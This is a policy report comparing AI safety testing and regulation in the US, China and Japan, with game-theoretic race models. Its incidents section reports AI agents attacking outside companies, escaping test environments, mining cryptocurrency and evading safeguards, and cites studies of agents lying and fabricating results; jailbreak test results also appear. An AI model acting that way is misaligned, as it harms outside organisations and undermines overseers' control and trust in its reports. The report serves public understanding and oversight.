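More usefully, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the main dangers: hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This agrees with the results in the index's "risk assessment" domain, which covers the tests companies have carried out on their current flagship models. Every American company passed, though xAI only just did, and every Chinese company failed, as did Mistral. This is the clearest difference between the two countries in the index.

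Companies may also test models without publishing the results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the accompanying documents mentioned no safety tests, but that DeepSeek might have run some privately. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses.

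If those claims are true, DeepSeek is more careful than its public record suggests. But private tests help outsiders less than published ones. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, for example, hospitals can prepare only if somebody tells them.

### Safety work in China

Chinese researchers study many of the same dangers as Western ones, and they are publishing far more than they used to. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, keeps a database of Chinese safety papers. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that the number added each month rose from a couple in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. The host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Many of the Chinese papers have close Western counterparts, on subjects such as whether AI systems can copy themselves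 or behave differently when they detect a test.

Concordia AI also tests models itself, and its recent results are mixed. In May 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025. The framework sets two limits for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards. If it crosses the red line, its development or release should stop. The laboratory applied these limits to about 20 Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observes in his newsletter, Import AI, that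 the laboratory's findings were similar to those of Western researchers.

The Chinese government supports some of this work. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank, tests Chinese models for safety. It released results for 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks in February 2026. CAICT has identified serious risks, but ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that most of its results are anonymous. A hospital choosing between two Chinese models could not tell from anonymous results which is more dangerous. CAISI, by contrast, names the Chinese models it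 tests.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), also signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu had already signed an international pledge that required companies to publish safety frameworks. By June 2026, neither Zhipu nor Mistral, which signed the same pledge, had published one.

Chinese safety research is well ahead of what Chinese companies publish about their own products, but there are signs that the companies are starting to do more. AI Safety in China reports that ByteDance set up a new safety department in 2026 and that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi are creating their own safety-evaluation teams, according to El Balad's *رويترز*, a summary of a Reuters investigation.

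### How models respond to harmful requests

Tests of the models themselves show large differences between Chinese companies. In late 2025, Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe responses |
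|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | over 99% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% | over 99% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 42% | 81% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 32% | 87% |

MiniMax matched the best American model, while one of Alibaba's two models was far weaker than the other. MiniMax's result shows that a Chinese developer can train a model to refuse reliably, so weak refusals probably reflect how much effort a company puts in. However, a fixed set of prompts doesn't test how reliably a model would refuse someone who kept trying new ones.

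A less formal test gave a worse impression of Chinese safeguards. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes getting instructions for making explosives and poisons from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max within minutes, using a simple method that OpenAI had blocked long before. DeepSeek's own technical papers also show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

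### The Kimi K3 test

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. One benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in part of the Chrome web browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with a leading American result of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

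The institutes also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no staff or software to fight off the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

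Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these offensive tasks. But the test doesn't compare its safeguards with American ones, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models have safeguards switched on.

The results can still give a rough idea of how good the American safeguards would need to be. The best closed model completed the simulated attack in seven of ten attempts with its safeguards off. If the public version's safeguards blocked a share b of such attempts, its success rate would be

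0.7 × (1 − b)

This falls below Kimi K3's rate of 0.1 once b exceeds about 86%. The more capable model would be three and a half times as useful to a hacker as Kimi K3 if its safeguards blocked half of all attempts, but only about a third as useful if they blocked 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, since ten attempts is a small sample and a real hacker could keep rewording a request until one got through. But they show why measuring a model's danger requires considering both its capability and its willingness to help.

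### When systems went beyond their tests

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that went beyond what their developers had intended. The table lists the main public cases.

| System | What happened | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents (July) | About 700 of some 1,200 agents in a hacking test joined an attack on Hugging Face | Break-in at an outside company |
| OpenAI agent (disclosed in September) | It gained access to an Australian government health portal | Breach of a public service |
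| Anthropic's models (disclosed in July) | Three models attacked real targets during wrongly configured tests | Three organisations breached |
| Meta's model | It left its testing environment | Reported as a breach |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | It left a testing environment | No attempt to attack other companies |
| ROME, an Alibaba-linked agent | It connected to an outside computer and used company machines to mine cryptocurrency | Diverted computing power; security systems stopped it |
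| DeepSeek's agents | They tried to get around safeguards during training | DeepSeek tightened access controls |

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated it in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. In Anthropic's case, harmful software from one model ran on 15 outside systems, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

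Kimi K3's escape is less well documented. The claim that the model got out of a testing environment supplied by UK AISI comes from Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Testing by outsiders can also go wrong. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

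American systems caused the most serious of these incidents, plausibly because they are more capable. In laboratory tests, both countries' models show similar tendencies. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found at least 20 studies describing deception, self-copying or attempts to cross set limits by agents running on Chinese models. In one study, where agents competed for a simulated contract, Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions and DeepSeek's in 84%. American models produced similar results. In another study, both Chinese and American agents sometimes made up files or results instead of admitting that they could not finish a task.

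If the tendencies are similar, the more skilled system can do more harm when it goes wrong. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target on ExploitBench, so it would probably have struggled to break into a well-defended company even if it had tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that he thought the Chinese cases were not very dangerous yet, but that misbehaviour would be harder to deal with as agents became more competent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered incidents like the American ones.

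But the record could be misleading. American companies have more chips, so they can run more agents at once, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. These companies may also be more likely to disclose incidents. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or avoided being shut down, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warned that incidents in China might go unreported. The ROME case also shows that a system doesn't have to be near the frontier to do something its developers never asked for.

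The incidents are therefore decent evidence that failures get worse as models become more capable, but they do little to show that American companies are more careless. No Chinese system is known to have broken into an outside organisation, but this will be stronger evidence of safety if it is still true once Chinese models can hack as well as today's best American ones.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

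Open weights limit what a developer can do about misuse. When China Media Project tried one of its prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the project's accounts. Moonshot could not cut off someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, and that person could also train the model to stop refusing requests.

A developer also cannot take back a dangerous release. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out to be able to generate sexual images of children. The original download was eventually removed from the internet, but copies still circulate widely.

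One safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded is leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model, so people who downloaded it got a more capable hacking tool. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results, and a skilled user could try to restore the lost ability with further training.

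Large models are at least hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, which is more than five of Nvidia's Rubin chips can hold in memory. An ordinary criminal can't run the model on a laptop, but a well-funded group could rent the chips. Developers can also distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one that needs fewer chips.

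Open weights help defenders too. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. Whether open weights help attackers more than defenders probably depends on how quickly people repair the weaknesses that AI finds. A large software company might repair them in days, but a small hospital with an old computer system might take months.

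Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes the China technology expert Samm Sacks, who argues that what matters is who owns and runs the server, not who made the model. This is a good answer to worries about sending data to China, because an American company that runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own machines keeps its data at home. Her argument doesn't help much with misuse, because a criminal can choose a server that nobody monitors.

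The lag between open and closed models also limits how long safeguards on closed models can protect the public. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that continues, a hacking ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards in January will be available in a downloadable model between May and August. The safeguards give defenders several months to prepare before criminals can get the same ability.

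### Country, capability, openness or company size

*Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that Chinese systems are a serious and growing threat to American security, partly because anyone can download them. But the American companies OpenAI and Meta have also released open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba now keeps the weights of its best model private. A dangerous model released with open weights would be impossible to recall whether it was American or Chinese. However, most of the strongest open models come from China, so the risk from open weights currently comes mostly from Chinese releases.

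Company size explains little of the difference in scores on the index. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and Z.ai is far smaller, yet their scores differ by only 0.01 points. Meta is much larger than Anthropic, but its score is about half as high.

Capability explains more, since the three companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models, and a company has more reason to test for dangerous abilities when its model might have them. Transformer, for example, wrote that DeepSeek V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. If capability were the whole explanation, Chinese companies should test and publish more as their models improve. Moonshot's filtering and the new safety teams suggest that this has begun.

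But capability can't explain all of the difference in published testing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long report on its dangers, which included an outside group's tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Chinese developers reached about that level in May 2024. More than two years later, their models were far better than GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis still could not find a Chinese frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

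National conditions probably account for part of the remaining difference. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have not faced the same public scrutiny as American ones, or the same pressure from employees and executives who want to slow down. The two countries also impose different legal duties on developers. Even so, xAI's grades show that an American company can still do little on safety, and MiniMax's refusal scores show that a Chinese company's models can match the best American ones on at least one safeguard.

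## How do the American, Chinese and Japanese governments regulate dangerous AI?

No national law in the United States, China or Japan requires developers to show, before release, that a model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. China reviews AI services before the public can use them, but mainly checks the content they produce. The US government tests new models if their developers agree. Japan can investigate and advise companies, and is now drafting its first penalties. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

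| | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers test for dangerous abilities? | Not under federal law; California makes large developers publish a testing plan and follow it | They must assess public services, mainly for content; a binding standard for agents is in draft | No |
| Must they tell the government? | Not under federal law; California requires reports of serious incidents | Yes, through registration and incident reports | They must cooperate with investigations, but face no penalty for refusing |
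| Can the government stop a release? | It can cut off foreign users through export controls | Yes, for services offered to the public | No |
| Has it ever done so? | Once, in June 2026 | Yes, over content and missing registration | No |

None of the three governments is known to have stopped a training run.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Zvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, quotes a complaint by Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that no federal law covers how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary procedure instead:

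1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA sets a threshold on it.
2. A model above the threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
4. The agencies help choose the trusted partners who get it next.

The threshold concerns hacking, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not meet it. Outsiders also can't check whether the government applies the threshold consistently, because the benchmark is secret.

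Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. The first would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off the signing in May because he worried that the order would weaken the American lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final text says that nothing in the section on testing authorises mandatory licensing of new models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration has since completed the details of the procedure.

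Most of the leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit theirs before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI wants Congress to require such tests and independent audits. The Decoder points out that this would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford the reviews more easily than small ones.

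US federal action since the summer has mostly created new bodies and promises. In the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump called morally binding, AI companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the work. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of 2026 to appoint the auditors and that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether the audits will be thorough.

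In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation". Neither body gives the government new power to inspect a model or delay its release.

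### How the government cut off two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his administration used export controls to much the same effect. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were subject to the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). These rules normally cover goods and technology that leave the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States.

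The directive therefore barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 at the end of June, less than three weeks after the directive.

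Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's limits on hacking. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses, which the company said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not give the company details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

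Export controls were poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and the directive shut out foreign employees who might have helped to fix it. Such an order also would not stop a company's American staff from training a more dangerous model or using it internally.

The episode also shows why companies might want a proper law. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic had called two days before the directive for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. It objected that the directive did not follow fair, fact-based rules. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Juan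 Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing who gets early access to models could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though it would probably be slower.

### State laws

The main binding American rules on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer writes its own plan, so even a careless company could comply.

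California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident. Laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027 allow 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). Even 72 hours is a long time if an AI agent has copied itself to outside servers.

Congress could also override the state laws. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, argues that it should, because developing frontier models is a national matter. A federal law would give companies a single set of duties, but safety would suffer if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced.

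### What China checks before release

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to assess any service that could influence public opinion and register it with the authorities before launch. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, followed in July 2026. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) summarises the December 2025 draft of those rules, which required a new security assessment when a service launched, changed its technology substantially, or reached one million registered users. Providers also had to respect "core socialist values" and remind users to take a break after two hours of use.

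These rules mainly control content (what a model says) rather than capability (what it can do). A model could avoid every politically sensitive answer and still be very good at hacking, so the two need different tests. An assessor checks content by asking a chatbot many questions and reading the answers. To check for hacking ability, the assessor gives the model a computer and some software with a known weakness, then sees whether it can break in.

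China's content rules can also limit harmful abilities that consist of giving advice, because a model trained to refuse forbidden subjects may also refuse to explain how to make a bomb. But the model still contains the knowledge, and training it to refuse those subjects does not stop an agent from breaking into a computer while doing another task. Kimi K3 is subject to China's content rules, yet it attempted every hacking task that British and American testers gave it in July.

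Chinese authorities enforce the content rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that by June 2025, platforms supervised by Shanghai's internet regulator had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. The regulator also summoned the company behind a chatbot app whose characters produced vulgar content. Penalties nationwide were mostly for content violations and missing registrations.

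On paper, China requires fast incident reporting. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours, compared with California's 15 days. A separate guide for generative AI calls for immediate reports of some serious incidents, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. Its examples of serious incidents include large data leaks and grave breaches of socialist values, but a company could follow the guide closely and still have no procedure for a model that hid its abilities during a test.

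### China's newer rules on dangerous abilities

Chinese policy documents treat loss of control over AI as a serious risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 described the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that covers risk monitoring in general terms but doesn't name any ability that developers must test for.

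A Chinese policy from May 2026 requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says would be the world's first. China could have a binding rule on dangerous capability before the United States does if the standard specifies which tests an agent must pass, but the standard will add little to the May policy if it mostly requires companies to have suitable procedures.

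China's toughest proposal on dangerous abilities is in its draft export controls. It would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Unlike the content rules, this ban deals directly with what a model can do. The better-known part of the draft would require licences for the largest and highest-ranked models. The commerce ministry said the controls should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reports.

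The draft would ban Chinese companies from publishing such a model's weights abroad, but it would not stop them or the Chinese government from running the model at home. It also exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to rush out models before the rule becomes final. The registration that companies must already complete covers the technology's recipient and intended use, so officials learn little from it about how dangerous the technology is.

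The June American directive had the same limitation. Each government found it easier to deny foreigners access to a dangerous model than to decide whether its own companies should have built it.

### Japan's rules for other countries' models

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, partly because the government thought the country was falling behind in AI. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the aim is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. While drafting the bill, the government planned to name offending companies publicly but not to fine them, according to The Japan News' *Govt Preparing Bill on Naming Malicious AI Companies* (2025).

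The Act also commits Japan to helping write international rules based on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct, and companies can report publicly on how they follow it. Neither Japan nor its partners can use the code to stop a company from releasing an AI system.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, does the technical work. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the national AI plan gave the institute a larger role in testing advanced models. The revision was drafted in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find software flaws. According to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today, the institute is to test models' hacking ability and seek access to the newest models through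 developers and foreign governments. It needs their cooperation because most of the models that worry Japan are built in other countries.

Voluntary cooperation has already failed in some cases. On 27 November a government panel published the outline of a stricter law and, according to Infobae, acknowledged in it that some companies had not responded to investigations. This is useful evidence about voluntary systems in general, but it applies less to the United States, where the government is a large customer and has shown that it can hurt a company that displeases it.

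The proposed law would cover highly capable services, including foreign ones, that have enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Providers would have to prevent their services from helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and report serious harm. If a company fell short, the government would first recommend a correction and then order one. Only a company that ignored an order or a demand for information could be fined.

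The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $627,000, although the official outline gives no figure. At its August rate of revenue, Moonshot earns that much in under six hours. A large developer would probably care more about public embarrassment or the risk of losing Japanese government customers than about the fine. The bill should go to parliament in 2027, so its terms could change.

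### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model or offers a service, but some of the worst dangers could appear earlier, while employees are testing a new model or using it to build the next one. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a review limited to finished products might never have examined those agents.

The American 30-day review could also come too late. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. If Anthropic had submitted the model 30 days before the announcement, employees would still have been using it for 12 days before the government saw it.

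China's 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. The outline of Japan's new law excludes services with no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country. It also avoids directly punishing companies for their research activities.

California's SB 53 is an exception because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries. These summaries could warn officials about a dangerous model before its release. But the developers write them, and the law gives California no power to halt their work.

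China's draft ethics rules from August 2025 would have outside experts review certain AI research projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems and on systems that could steer public opinion. This review could happen before a company had a product to register. To improve safety, the experts would need to test the system as it developed, since a written proposal may not reveal what the finished model can do.

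### What would happen if their own developers led?

American developers already lead, so the American government's approach to dangerous AI is partly known. The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with the companies for testing, and worries about losing the lead to China delayed even the voluntary order. It acted quickly when it saw a specific danger in Fable 5, but in secret and under a law meant for exports. Without new legislation, its response to the next dangerous model will probably depend on who is in office and how well the model's developer gets on with them.

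China would be better able to stop one of its own companies. It already takes services offline, and it made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, so a Chinese developer couldn't count on escaping Beijing's control by moving abroad. Knowing when to act is the weaker part of its system, because officials who mainly check content could miss a dangerous ability until it caused an incident.

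Chinese regulators have found it easier to identify dangers because China's developers are behind, so foreign companies run into problems first. In September 2026, a senior official at China's internet regulator warned about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done this. If Chinese developers led, regulators would need to find such problems through their own tests, and the proposed standard for agents would matter much more than it does now.

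Japan's rules would need the most rewriting, since they are based on the assumption that the most dangerous models come from abroad. But the Japanese government would have more influence over a leading national developer through funding than through the proposed fines. It has promised Noetra up to 10,000 times the reported maximum fine, and could make further payments depend on safety tests as well as progress. However, after spending that much to catch up, the government might be reluctant to stop the project just as it took the lead.

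## Does a longer lead make the leading country more careful?

One of the main arguments for widening the American lead over China is that a longer lead gives American developers more time to spend on safety. A developer that is a year ahead, for example, can spend an extra month on testing without losing first place. Mathematical models of technology races support this argument under some conditions. In 2026, however, American companies slowed down mainly after their own systems had caused incidents, and their closest rivals were other American companies.

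### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

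A team's payoff depends on who wins and whether the system is safe:

- 1 if the team wins and its system is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

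1. It can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e).
2. It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score. It then wins, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ.

The follower gains nothing by cutting safety as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team.

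| Enmity (e) | Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, the follower expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from letting the leader win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so the follower would overtake and the leader would lose the race.

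The units are invented, so the percentages show how safety changes with the lead and the enmity, but they don't estimate the real danger from AI. A lead four times as long makes the leader four times as safe, while doubling the enmity halves its safety. A policy that widened the lead but made the rival more hostile could therefore leave the leader no safer. If the lead Δ rose from 0.1 to 0.2 while the enmity e rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2.

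### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. Capabilities fall evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
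| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. When µ is 2, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would win it the race, so it has less reason to take that risk. If every team can see that the race is close, the top two both take fewer precautions.

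These results depend on the model's parameters. With less enmity, a race in which every team's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and µ is high, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Adding luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If one country's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

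1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a score advantage of 0.1, the stronger country wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the stronger country always wins and the leader's safety is Δ/e again. The follower's safety is then 1 − e times the leader's, so at maximum enmity the follower takes no precautions at all.

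Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are generally safer when luck plays a larger role, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by less. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when luck matters so little that small advantages are very decisive. In one of their simulations, public knowledge became the riskier of the two at m = 6, where m measures how decisive an advantage is.

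Another version of the model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's care prevents only part of the danger. This version fits AI better than the original. The agents that attacked outside companies in 2026 did so before any developer had won the race, and a system from the second-best developer can also do damage.

A longer lead can increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In that paper, a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile follower with little hope of catching up carefully may gamble on an unsafe system because that can look like its only chance.

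### How well the models fit AI

The race models assume one winner and one prize, but AI development has no obvious finish line, and a company that loses first place in March can regain it in May. Developers also don't know how safe their own systems are. OpenAI could not have looked up the probability that its agents would attack Hugging Face, and if it had badly underestimated that probability, a longer lead would not have made it more careful.

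Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down. A coding agent that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, so training it to obey can improve the product. A trade-off between safety and speed is more likely for precautions that customers never see, such as a month of testing for dangerous abilities.

Safety is also the only use for a lead in these models. In practice, a leader can use it to earn money or get further ahead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe historical examples. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the first atomic bomb, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. During the Cold War, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, yet by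 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

The early American satellite programme fits the models well. President Eisenhower gave its speed little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The programme then sped up, and the first American satellite followed four months after Sputnik. These cases suggest that a country hurries when a rival catches up, but does not reliably slow down when it finds itself ahead.

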